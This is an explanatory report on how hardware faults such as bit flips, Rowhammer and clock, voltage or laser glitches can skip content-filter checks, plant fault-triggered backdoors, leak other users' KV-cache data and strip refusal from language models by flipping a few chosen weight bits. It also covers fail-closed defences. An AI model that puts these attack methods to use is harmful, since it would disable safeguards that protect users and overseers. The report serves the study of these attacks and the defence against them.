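# Whether hardware faults during AI inference can bypass safety checks or leak information

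## How a hardware fault changes what a neural network computes

A hardware fault is an error in a chip or in memory that changes a stored value or the result of a computation. The simplest kind is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. Some faults are accidents, but researchers and attackers also cause them on purpose, which is called fault injection. For artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use, the two main questions are whether a fault can make the system skip a safety check and answer a request it would normally decline, and whether a fault can make it reveal a secret, such as the model itself or another user's text.

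### Weights, layers and inference

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Neurons are grouped into layers, and each layer's outputs, after a further simple operation, become the next layer's inputs. Training sets the weights, and inference applies the trained network to new inputs. A large language model has billions of weights and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running every layer for each token.

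During inference, the weights are stored in memory, usually that of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which most large models run. If a bit flips in a stored weight, every later computation that uses the weight gets the wrong value, even in later answers, until the operator loads a clean copy. A passing fault in the arithmetic corrupts only the current result and anything computed from it.

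### What one flipped bit does to a number

How far a flip moves a weight depends on the number format. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. Half precision, a 16-bit format that Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PRISONBREAK*, describe as common for language models, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Its value is (−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(e − 15), where s is the sign bit, f is the fraction and e is the exponent field read as a whole number. Their example is a weight of −0.1094, which is −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. Here is what single flips do to it:

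| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 01011 1100000000 | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ = −0.1094 |
| third fraction bit | 1 01011 1110000000 | −1.875 × 2⁻⁴ = −0.1172 |
| sign bit | 0 01011 1100000000 | +1.75 × 2⁻⁴ = +0.1094 |
| lowest exponent bit | 1 01010 1100000000 | −1.75 × 2⁻⁵ = −0.0547 |
| highest exponent bit | 1 11011 1100000000 | −1.75 × 2¹² = −7,168 |

The flip in the last row is the most dangerous because it can make a single weight dominate its neuron's sum. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Weights smaller than 2 in magnitude have a 0 in that position, so the flip multiplies them, and most weights are far smaller than 2.

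Laboratories usually release new language models in a different 16-bit format, BF16, according to Red Hat's *LLM quantization guide* (2026). BF16 uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the fraction, so flipping the top exponent bit has an even larger effect. It would turn −0.1094 into roughly −3.7 × 10³⁷. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan point out in *TFL* (2026) that the result is infinity for some weights.

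Operators convert the weights of most deployed models from 16 bits to smaller formats, a step known as quantization, because smaller numbers take less memory and often run faster. The 8-bit integer format, INT8, stores each weight as a whole number q between −128 and 127. The system recovers an approximate weight as S × (q − Z), where S is a scale and Z is a zero-point, both often shared by a whole layer. With S = 0.002 and Z = 0, the weight in the example becomes −55, which stands for −0.110. The worst single bit flip turns −55 into 73, or +0.146, which is wrong but still an ordinary size for a weight.

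*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error in a neuron's sum when every stored bit flips independently with a small probability p. For B-bit integers, the expected squared error is about p(4^B − 1)/3 times the sum of the squared inputs, measured in integer steps. This error is bounded for a given B. The bound is far higher for floating point, because the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits. INT8 is most vulnerable in its shared scale, where a single flip distorts every weight in the layer. In a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a random flip has about one chance in 3.4 million of hitting the 40 bits that store the scale and zero-point, but an attacker who can choose the bit can target them directly.

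Physical tests give the same ranking. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), electromagnetic pulses greatly reduced the accuracy of small embedded networks with floating-point weights, mainly by flipping exponent bits and producing invalid values, while INT8 networks lost much less. However, accuracy is a limited measure of whether safety checks survive a fault, because a network can keep nearly all of its accuracy and still lose one particular behaviour.

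Not every error reaches the output. A wrong weight has no effect when its input is zero. In Bacellar and colleagues' model of how errors pass through successive layers, an error fades if each layer shrinks differences and grows if each layer enlarges them. They assume that bit flips are independent, but caution that real faults often come in clusters.

### Where faults come from

Radiation is the classic cause of hardware faults. A particle from a cosmic ray can disturb a circuit enough to change a bit. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), mentions a voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes and attributes the error to a cosmic ray. The size of the error is consistent with a change to a single bit, since 4,096 is 2¹².

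In large data centres, defective chips are now a bigger worry than radiation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 compute chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, whereas the industry expects 500 or fewer. It estimates that around 1,000 per million produce wrong results without any warning. Some of these chips are defective from the start and others degrade in service, usually well before normal ageing would explain it. They also produce errors repeatedly. Among AI chips already known to be defective, the median rate during training jobs was about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checked running time. Meta (2025) puts silent faults at about one per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for random bit flips caused by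 radiation, and reports that some devices begin to fail only after months of use.

Rowhammer differs from the other deliberate methods because it needs only a program. Computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row at short intervals. The interval is 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory that *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied. Repeatedly accessing one row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and if a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. A program without special privileges can therefore change data that the operating system forbids it to write.

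Rowhammer requires the attacker's program to run on the same physical machine or GPU as the victim's (co-location). The attacker also needs some luck, because only some memory cells can be flipped. Modern memory chips give extra refreshes to the neighbours of heavily used rows, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around that protection.

The other common methods disturb the chip from outside:

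- A voltage glitch briefly moves the power supply out of its normal range, and a clock glitch upsets the signal that paces the chip. Either can make a circuit record a value before it is ready. Clock glitches can also make a processor skip an instruction, and they need access to the wiring that distributes the clock, as *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) notes.
- An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil disturbs one region of a chip. The coil has to be very close.
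- A laser can flip a single chosen bit, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's packaging first.

These methods normally require physical access, although an attacker with privileged control of a machine's power management can sometimes cause voltage and clock glitches without it. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs $50 to $600 for voltage or clock glitching and from $500 to more than $50,000 for lasers. Someone who owns a robot or a car can open it on a bench, but a cloud customer has no physical access to the provider's servers, so Rowhammer is the relevant threat there.

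### Error correction and silent corruption

The standard defence against memory faults is an error-correcting code (ECC). When the system writes data, it computes a few check bits and stores them alongside. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has changed, the pattern of mismatches shows which. In the scheme that Lin and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's workstation GPUs, one byte of check bits protects every 16 bytes of data. The code can repair any single flip. It can detect any two flips but not repair them, so the GPU aborts its running programs and needs a reset. With three or more flips, the code may change the wrong bit and return corrupted data as if it were correct.

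Radiation can also cause multiple bit flips, without an attacker. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* describes neutron-beam tests that produced multi-bit errors in GPU memory. These errors tended to fall close together.

A second gap matters more for defective chips. ECC protects data only while it is in memory. If an arithmetic unit produces a wrong sum, the memory system computes correct check bits for the wrong number, and the later comparison shows no mismatch. When hardware gives a wrong result and reports no error, engineers call it silent data corruption. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, distinguishes four outcomes of a fault. The output may be unaffected, the hardware may correct the error, the hardware may detect the error without being able to correct it, or, worst of all, the wrong output may pass unnoticed.

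Silent corruption inside a GPU is hard to observe, so Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They placed permanent defects, one at a time, in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU and ran 63 small test programs. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang. Half of the corrupted values had turned to zero, 48 per cent were wrong but valid numbers, and only 1 per cent were infinities or the "not a number" code, which software can easily screen for. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40 per cent had just one flip, and exponent bits were the least affected.

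Those results limit how far the worked example above applies. A single flip in the top exponent bit is a fair model of a memory error that an attacker has chosen, but a poor model of what a defective arithmetic unit does.

### Four places where a fault can matter

A hardware fault could weaken a language model's refusal, which is its trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Refusal is spread through the same weights that produce every other answer. A fault that alters the right weights could weaken it for every user, even when requests are worded normally. An accidental fault is unlikely to do this, because trained networks tolerate most random changes to their weights. An attacker, however, can search a copy of the model beforehand for the weights that refusal depends on most.

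Many services add a content filter, a separate classifier or rule that can block an input or output. A neural network filter usually produces a score, such as an estimated probability that a text is harmful. A fault can lower the score enough to let harmful text through or raise it enough to block harmless text. The filter's weights are separate from the main model's, so a bit flip in one set does not change the other.

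Program code compares the score with a threshold and then blocks the item or lets it pass. A fault can strike that code or the processor running it. If the processor skips the instruction that leads to the block, the item passes even though its score is correct. GPU memory holds program code as well as data, and in *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed what a model computed by altering a single branch in that code.

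The way the code is written also determines whether the filter fails open (lets items through) or fails closed (blocks them) when it malfunctions. Suppose a fault turns the score into "not a number". Under standard floating-point rules, any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. Code that blocks an item when its score is above 0.5 will therefore let it through, while code that allows an item only when its score is below 0.5 will block it, even though the two programs behave almost identically without the fault.

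Keeping users' data private from one another depends on records of which memory each program or request can use. Operating systems and GPUs have page tables, which determine the parts of memory each program can reach. Language-model services also store intermediate results for each token in a KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result it holds), so they don't have to reprocess all the earlier text for every new token. These results carry information about the user's text. Serving programs such as the widely used, open-source vLLM divide the cache into numbered blocks and record in a block table which blocks belong to which request.

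A single bit flip in this table can make the model read another user's data. Suppose a block holds 16 tokens and two users, Anna and Ben, each send 32. Anna's row lists blocks 1 and 2, and Ben's lists blocks 3 and 4. In binary, 1 is 01 and 3 is 11, so one flip can change Anna's first entry from 1 to 3. The model then continues Anna's answer with part of Ben's text as its context. Nothing crashes, because 3 is a valid block number. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026), which identified this weakness, explains that a network can absorb many small errors in its weights, but one changed table entry sends the model to different data.

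### How strong the evidence can be

Most studies of these questions begin by emulating faults in software. The researcher overwrites a value in a running program and observes the result. This method is exact and takes little effort, so researchers can run thousands of trials. It shows what a given bit flip would do, but not whether real hardware would flip that bit in that direction at a useful moment. Rowhammer often can't produce the required flip. A circuit simulation, such as the one by Tung and colleagues, represents the physical cause more closely, but it still uses a model of the chip.

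Producing a physical fault on test hardware shows that the bit flip can happen under the test's conditions. Those conditions can favor the attacker, since the experimenters may have picked a vulnerable memory chip, switched ECC off or known every weight of the model. Wang and colleagues emulated the fault in seven language models and then produced it with Rowhammer in a proof of concept.

The strongest evidence that hardware faults can bypass safety checks or leak information would be a recorded case in a deployed system. Google and Meta have found faulty chips that silently corrupt data in machines in daily service, but a corrupted result doesn't necessarily make a safety check fail. Meta writes that corruptions during inference "can bypass policies related to privacy or integrity", but it describes no incident in which this happened.

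## Laboratory faults in classifiers that guard a decision

A hardware fault can defeat a safety check most directly by making the processor skip it. Smart-card designers faced this problem long before anyone tried the attack on a neural network. A bank card compares the PIN a customer types with the correct one, and a well-timed disturbance can make the card's processor skip the comparison and accept a wrong PIN.

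Engineers call this fault an instruction skip. A program is a list of machine instructions, such as "add", "compare" and "jump to another place". After an instruction skip, the processor carries on as if one of them had been blank. According to *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014), researchers had by then produced instruction skips on several kinds of embedded processor, using clock glitches, voltage glitches and lasers. An attacker can therefore often delete a step from a program, but can rarely replace it with one of their choice, which is much harder.

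### The first laser experiments

In *DeepLaser* (2018), Breier, Hou and colleagues were the first to cause physical faults in a neural network. A 2017 study had only simulated them. They targeted the ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit chip on the Arduino Uno hobby board, running a network with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. They opened the chip's packaging and fired one laser pulse at the silicon while the chip computed an activation function, the operation applied to each neuron's sum.

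The effect depended on the function. ReLU normally keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0, but after the fault it returned 0 for every input. The sigmoid function turns a sum x into a number between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When the chip skipped the instruction that negates x, the correct output y became 1 − y. A similar skip in the hyperbolic tangent function reversed the sign of its output. Softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities that add up to 1, returned either nothing or invalid values, but never a wrong class.

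This small network was random and did no useful task. To estimate the effect on a working classifier, Breier and colleagues simulated the same faults in larger networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. To succeed more than half the time, an attacker had to fault at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer at once, or three quarters if the layer used ReLU, so a single skip inside a hidden layer is usually not enough.

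Lasers are also awkward to use, but an attacker can cause faults without one. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) describes the instruction skip as the easiest fault to achieve in practice, because a cheap clock or voltage glitch can cause it. *DeepBaR* (2024) cites two earlier attacks, CLKSCREW and VoltJockey, that used the software controls for voltage and clock speed to skip instructions on ARM processors without physical access.

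### Reversing a yes-or-no classifier

The last step of a network is a better target than a hidden layer, because no later layer can reduce the error. Lee, Kim and colleagues showed this in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures* (2025), using an ARM Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller. Their two-class networks produce a single sigmoid score, y, and the program picks one class if y is above 0.5 and the other if it is not. A clock glitch made the chip skip the negation in the sigmoid calculation, so y became 1 − y, as in the laser experiment.

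A glitch cut the accuracy of one network, which told handwritten 0s from 1s, from 100 per cent to 1.2 per cent on 1,000 images. In three larger networks that told photographs of dogs from cats, accuracy fell from 90–96 per cent to 1.1–4.4 per cent. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the glitch reversed the answers rather than randomised them. In networks with ten classes, a glitch during softmax made the chip output the first class for most images, and accuracy on digits fell from 95.9 to 16.1 per cent.

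This attack needs a direct electrical connection to the chip's clock and knowledge of the program. Lee and colleagues timed the fault using the chip's power consumption, which is more realistic than the usual laboratory method of having the device send a signal at the right moment. They tested only one model of microcontroller, and they caution that clock glitches may not work well on general-purpose processors.

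### Other small devices

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 earlier lines of physical experiments on neural networks. All of them used microcontrollers, small AI accelerators or FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure), and none used a data-centre GPU. Most were meant to cause wrong classifications, and two were meant to recover a model's parameters.

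A 2025 experiment by Malik and colleagues on an AMD FPGA comes closest to skipping a comparison. The circuit's last step compares the scores of all the classes to find the highest. A single clock glitch made the circuit pass over whichever class the attackers chose, so it misclassified images of that class. The attackers had to know the hardware's design and disturb its internal clock.

Bhasin and Picek, also in 2025, needed less knowledge of their target. They aimed electromagnetic pulses at the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial USB accelerator, without knowing how it worked inside. About 21 per cent of the pulses caused a misclassification. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that fault rates measured on FPGAs do not apply directly to finished chips like this one, because the ways of causing a fault differ.

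*DeepStrike* (2021) describes an attack that needs no physical access. Two users shared one FPGA, and one of them disturbed the power supply enough to significantly lower the accuracy of the other's digit-reading network. The experiment ran on a development board that imitated a cloud service, and the researchers left tests on commercial clouds for later work.

### Backdoors that need a fault

People soon notice a classifier that gets most answers wrong. A backdoor is harder to spot because it is a behaviour that appears only when the attacker supplies a trigger.

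Hommes and colleagues used a physical fault to trigger a backdoor in small image classifiers. They planted the backdoor by tampering with the training data or editing the weights, then ran the classifiers on Cortex-M4 chips. The networks had 8-bit integer weights and sorted either MNIST digits or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. An electromagnetic pulse or a voltage glitch changed one byte of data during inference, and the network then gave the class the attacker had chosen.

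Electromagnetic pulses produced the intended one-byte change in 5.8 to 34.3 per cent of attempts, and voltage glitches in 32.2 to 100 per cent, depending on the network and the layer. Whenever the change occurred, the backdoor worked. An attacker can keep trying, and in the setup where 13 per cent of the pulses succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was six. Without a planted backdoor, the same change did not affect the network's accuracy.

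The attacker has to tamper with the model before deployment, practise on an identical board and later bring equipment very close to the real one. The researchers also added timing signals to the program, which a real attacker would not have. Someone who can already edit a filter's weights could instead plant a backdoor that responds to a particular phrase or image and needs no hardware fault. The main advantage of using a fault is that the backdoor is harder to detect. Four standard backdoor detectors all missed the CIFAR-10 version with the trigger in the second layer, because the input image looks normal.

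In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor in a clean network while it was in use. A patch in the corner of an image triggered the backdoor. The team produced physical bit flips on a desktop computer, using three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers, and attacked two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10. On every module, the classifiers put close to 90 per cent of the images with the patch in the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83 per cent, compared with 90 to 94 per cent before the attack.

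The 90 per cent figure overstates what the bit flips achieved, because the patch often fools the network without them. The patch covers about a tenth of the image. On ResNet-20, it fooled the undamaged network 49 per cent of the time with floating-point weights and 62 per cent with 8-bit integers. On one of the modules, the bit flips raised these rates to 90 and 95 per cent.

This attacker must run a program on the same machine, as any Rowhammer attack requires. The attacker also needs a full copy of the model and must already know which of that machine's memory cells can flip.

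Roy and colleagues also tested OneFlip, an earlier attack designed to need only one bit flip. Hammering real memory also flipped other bits, and VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52.5 and 75.2 per cent, low enough for a user to notice. Their own attack allowed for these extra flips, and with 8-bit weights it used between 70 and 434 of them. A study that emulates one perfectly placed bit flip can therefore greatly understate the side effects an attack would have on real hardware.

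### What a fault does to a simple content filter

None of these classifiers was a content filter, but the same faults would affect a simple one in predictable ways. Suppose that a filter scores each text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and that the program applies this rule:

*If score > 0.5, block the text. Otherwise, let it pass.*

A harmful text arrives, and its correct score is 0.92.

One possible fault is a skipped instruction. The processor needs at least two instructions for this rule, a comparison and a jump that depends on its result. If it skips the jump, it runs the next instruction in the machine code, which blocks the text in some programs and lets it pass in others. If it skips the comparison, the jump depends on the result of an earlier comparison, so the text may or may not pass.

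A permanent defect can have the same effect. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of malware detectors built into hardware, considers a comparator whose output is stuck at one value because of an attack, a manufacturing defect or ageing. A content filter whose output was stuck at "harmless" would let every text through.

A fault can also corrupt the score. The glitch that Lee and colleagues used would turn a harmful text's score of 0.92 into 0.08, and the filter would let the text pass. It would also turn a harmless text's score of 0.03 into 0.97, and the filter would block it. A threshold kept in memory is just as vulnerable. In half precision, 0.5 is 2⁻¹, and a flip of the top exponent bit turns it into 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Every text would then pass because no score can exceed that threshold.

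The third possible score is "not a number" (NaN), which computers produce when a calculation has no meaningful answer, such as infinity minus infinity or zero times infinity. A bit flip that makes one weight infinite can therefore lead to a NaN score. Every ordered comparison with NaN is false, so this rule fails open and the text passes.

To make the rule fail closed, the programmer can spell out the condition for passing and block everything else:

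*If 0 ≤ score ≤ 0.5, let the text pass. Otherwise, block it.*

The filter now blocks any score that is NaN, negative or infinite. The seemingly equivalent rule "If not (score > 0.5), let the text pass" would let NaN through, because "NaN > 0.5" is false and its negation is therefore true.

The new rule still accepts a wrong score that falls within the normal range. Zero is the most worrying case, because silent corruption so often turned values to zero in the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues. A filter can guard against zeros as well if it scores how safe a text is instead of how harmful:

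*If 0.5 < safety ≤ 1, let the text pass. Otherwise, block it.*

For the harmful text in the example, the correct safety score is 0.08. The three rules respond to faults as follows:

| Fault | Block if score > 0.5 | Pass only if 0 ≤ score ≤ 0.5 | Pass only if 0.5 < safety ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| result becomes NaN | passes | blocks | blocks |
| result becomes −3 | passes | blocks | blocks |
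| result becomes 0 | passes | passes | blocks |
| threshold becomes 32,768 | passes | passes | blocks |
| result y becomes 1 − y | passes | passes | passes |

The safety rule still fails if the next exponent bit flips, because the threshold then drops from 0.5 to about 0.002 and the harmful text passes. The rule also cannot catch NaN values that are lost before they reach it. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examined 2,638 small GPU programs that language models had written and an earlier check had accepted. Of those that the relevant test could assess, 34.2 per cent failed to propagate NaN or infinite values. A filter that runs on such code may receive an ordinary-looking number instead of the NaN or infinite value that would have signalled a fault.

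Rewriting the rule doesn't protect against a reversed score or a skipped instruction, so the program needs a second, independent check. Lee and colleagues tested one in which the chip recalculated the sigmoid's input from its output and stopped if the result didn't match the original input. This caught every fault in the two-class test. It made the sigmoid step 89 per cent slower, but that step takes very little of the network's total running time. The equivalent checks for softmax caught 9,256 of 10,000 attempted faults. Most of the other attempts had failed to change the answer, and only 25 images ended up in the wrong class, which the researchers attributed to the network's ordinary errors.

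A device that stops when it detects a fault fails closed, but an attacker can still disable it with glitches. A second check also ends in a comparison and a jump, which another fault could skip. Hommes and colleagues protected one operation by computing it twice and comparing the results. None of 500 single pulses got past this protection, but their analysis shows that two well-timed faults could.

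Developers of ordinary software have already dealt with this problem. After *Mayhem* (2023) reported a weakness in sudo, the program that grants administrator rights on Linux, sudo's maintainers changed the code to make it more resistant to Rowhammer.

Some AI filters fail closed by design. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one that checks prompts to coding assistants for confidential data. The filter blocks the prompt if the classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns unreadable output, reports an error or gives an unknown verdict. The reasoning is that a missed leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only annoys a developer. These precautions work against faults that leave a visible sign, but if a fault changes the verdict to a well-formed "allow", the prompt still goes through.

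### Content filters for language models

No published experiment appears to have caused a physical fault in a real content filter or in a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is safe. In the closest test, described in *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) altered the stored input of Llama Guard, a widely known guard model. They report that it then missed 72 to 94 per cent of 50 harmful prompts. They report no physical fault in this test, and their overall success rates use bit-flip probabilities from other papers.

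The findings from small image classifiers are therefore untested on such filters. Some of the evidence should still apply, because the mathematics does not depend on the size of the machine. On both a server and a microcontroller, a sigmoid score reverses in the same way and comparisons with NaN are false. A small filter inside a camera or a household robot would be similar to the devices in these experiments, since its owner could open it and attach equipment.

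Timing a fault is harder in a data centre. The microcontrollers ran one program in a fixed order, at clock speeds between 7 and 32 megahertz, so each instruction ran at a predictable time. A server that handles many requests at once is far less predictable. Rowhammer is the more realistic threat there, but Roy and colleagues used it on networks much smaller than guard models. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, while the version of Llama Guard in *Cascade* has 8 billion. Roy and colleagues leave language models to future work.

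The effect of a fault also depends on how the classifier expresses its verdict. Llama Guard picks the word "safe" or "unsafe" from a large vocabulary. The softmax glitch that pushed ten-class networks towards their first class would probably make a guard model produce an unrelated word. A filter designed like PolicyGuard would then block the text because it could not recognise the verdict. To turn "unsafe" into "safe", an attacker would need a more specific fault than the one that reverses a sigmoid score.

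The harm a disabled filter would cause depends on the main model behind it. When Banerjee and colleagues tested both models without faults, the guard model blocked 63 per cent of the harmful prompts that a small Llama model had failed to refuse. A main model that refuses more reliably would leave fewer such prompts for the filter to catch.

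## Chosen bit flips that remove refusal from language models

A language model can also decline a harmful request without a separate filter. Training spreads this behaviour through billions of weights, so there is no single threshold or comparison for a fault to skip, and an attacker would have to change the weights themselves. *PRISONBREAK*, by Coalson and colleagues, was the first paper to show that changing 25 or fewer weights can be enough to remove refusal.

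An attacker can remove refusal from a language model by flipping bits in its stored weights, choosing flips that leave its other abilities intact. The change lasts until the operator reloads the model, and it works without a special prompt. People usually get around refusal with a jailbreak, a cleverly worded prompt that they have to include in every request.

### Results with emulated faults

Coalson and colleagues tested ten open models from five families (Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Tulu 3 and Qwen2), with 1.5 to 70 billion weights stored in half precision. In the main experiment they overwrote the chosen bits in software and assumed that hardware could flip any bit they picked. They then gave each model 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and counted the harmful answers.

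The undamaged models gave harmful answers to between 1 and 18 per cent of the requests. After 5 to 25 bit flips, they gave harmful answers to between 80 and 98 per cent, with an average of 90 per cent. The smaller Llama 2 model gave 2 harmful answers before the flips and 138 after.

The flips did little damage to the models' ordinary abilities, lowering average accuracy on a condensed set of general benchmarks by 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell most in mathematics, by an average of 5.6 points on school word problems and by 12 points in the worst case. An operator who watched only the overall score could easily miss the change.

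For comparison, GCG, a well-known jailbreak that adds a string of text to each request, succeeded 52 per cent of the time on the same models. A method that edits refusal out of the weights succeeded 80 per cent of the time and barely reduced accuracy, but it changed between 0.7 billion and 23 billion weights, far too many for Rowhammer to change with chosen bit flips.

### How the studies decide that an answer is harmful

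The attack success rate is the share of answers that HarmBench's classifier, itself a language model, labels harmful, rather than a score from people reading every answer.

This classifier can label nonsense as harmful. For comparison, Coalson and colleagues ran a simpler bit-flip attack adapted from earlier work on image classifiers. It scored 67 per cent on average, but it cut the models' accuracy by 15.5 points. Many of the answers labelled harmful agreed to the request and then repeated a word such as "sure" over and over. The researchers suspect that the classifier counted these answers because they contained no explicit refusal, so they consider the 67 per cent too high.

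The same classifier scored PrisonBreak, whose results could be somewhat inflated for the same reason. The researchers compared the answers and found that PrisonBreak's rarely broke down in this way. The repetitive answers they did find also contained harmful content. However, they give no success rate based on human judgement.

The choice of judge can greatly affect the measured rate of harmful answers. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) used three automated judges to label the same answers. For one version of Llama 3 8B with no flipped bits, two judges labelled 3 to 4 per cent of the answers harmful, while the third labelled 60 per cent. For another version with 13 flipped bits, the three figures were 35, 52 and 73 per cent. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two studies may therefore come from the judges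 rather than the attacks.

### Why so few bits are enough

A few bit flips can remove refusal because each one can change a weight greatly, and some weights influence refusal far more than others.

Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, each about 1 in size but with mixed signs, and weights of about 0.02. Most of the products cancel out, so the neuron's sum is typically around 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. If a fault changes one weight by 2, the sum shifts by 2 times that weight's input, or about 2, which is more than all the other weights together usually contribute. This happens at every token where that input is large, and the later layers all receive the altered value.

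Most such bit flips would either have no visible effect or turn the output into gibberish, so an attacker has to find the few that make the model answer instead of refusing. Refusal may be easy to remove because it depends so much on how an answer begins. The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that starts by complying tends to continue that way. In the researchers' early attempts, however, some models wrote "Sure" and then refused anyway.

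The effects of the flips also accumulate. In the smaller Llama 2 model, the success rate rose sharply at the sixth flip, reached 63 per cent after ten and ended at 87 per cent after 25. The last five flips added only about 5 percentage points.

Research without hardware faults also suggests that refusal can depend on very small parts of a network. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) describes software experiments that changed the activity of one neuron in each of seven models. According to one automated judge, the attack succeeded on about 92 per cent of the harmful requests in a separate test set. The experimenters set the neuron's output directly, which gave them finer control than a bit flip in memory would.

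### Training, size and internal signals

More safety training did not stop bit flips from removing refusal. The Vicuna models, which learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, needed 5 to 20 flips. The other four families, which also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, needed 13 to 25. Coalson and colleagues attribute the difference to the additional training.

That conclusion rests on only three Vicuna models, and the families differ in other ways. The largest Vicuna model needed 20 flips, compared with 13 for Tulu 3. Even if the explanation is right, the extra training only makes the attacker flip a few more bits.

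Larger models were not clearly more resistant either, although earlier studies of image classifiers had found that larger networks were. The attack's success rate rose from 87 per cent on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 98 per cent on the 70-billion version, but fell slightly from 93 per cent on the 7-billion version of Vicuna to 91 per cent on the 13-billion version.

The researchers also looked at what happens inside an altered model. Earlier work had identified a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. To find it, researchers average a model's activations (the numbers its layers produce) over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

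r = mean(activations for harmful requests) − mean(activations for harmless requests)

The more closely the activations for a new request line up with r, the more likely the model is to refuse. GCG weakens this alignment, and the method that edits billions of weights removes it entirely. After PrisonBreak's flips, the alignment stayed close to that of the undamaged model, yet the model answered. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the flips strengthen the activity that leads to an answer instead of suppressing the activity behind refusal. This explanation is tentative because they measured the alignment in only one Vicuna model. A separate analysis of Qwen2 7B supports it, since harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly different activations.

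*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its comparison of three other ways of undoing refusal by changing weights. One of them, a form of reinforcement learning, made the model more compliant but left its internal representation of safety intact. A monitor that reads the refusal signal might therefore still flag a harmful request after a PrisonBreak attack, but the signal alone would not show that the model had stopped refusing.

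### Physical faults on a GPU

The emulated results are a best case for the attacker. To test the attack on hardware, Coalson and colleagues used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They found only ten bits that would flip in the memory they examined, and limited the attack to changes those bits could produce. Two of the ten were useful, but the attack could use each repeatedly.

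They attacked one model from each family:

| Model | Success, emulated | Success, physical | Physical flips | Accuracy change, physical (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 94% | 91% | 19 | −2.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86% | 77% | 20 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 70% | 25 | −6.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87% | 81% | 20 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 93% | 69% | 24 | −2.4 |

The limits of real memory reduced the success rate by about 11 percentage points on average, and by 24 for Qwen2. This is still the strongest evidence that a hardware fault can remove refusal, because the flips happened in real GPU memory and the attacking program had only an ordinary user's privileges.

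The conditions favoured the attacker, who shared the GPU with the victim and knew the model's weights. Error correction (ECC) was also off. The researchers argue that operators often switch it off to save memory and time. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues have since used Rowhammer against GPUs with ECC on.

The physical test also covered only small models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 13 billion weights takes 26 gigabytes and fits on the A6000. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 would need 140 gigabytes, which is too much for that card, so the evidence for it comes only from emulation.

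### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. However, Coalson and colleagues argue that many services run openly published models, whose weights anyone can download.

PrisonBreak gives an attacker who has the model's weights influence over somebody else's service. Its other users may receive harmful answers, and any software that relies on the model to refuse loses that protection. The attack doesn't give the attacker any harmful text they couldn't already get, because they can remove refusal from their own copy without attacking any hardware.

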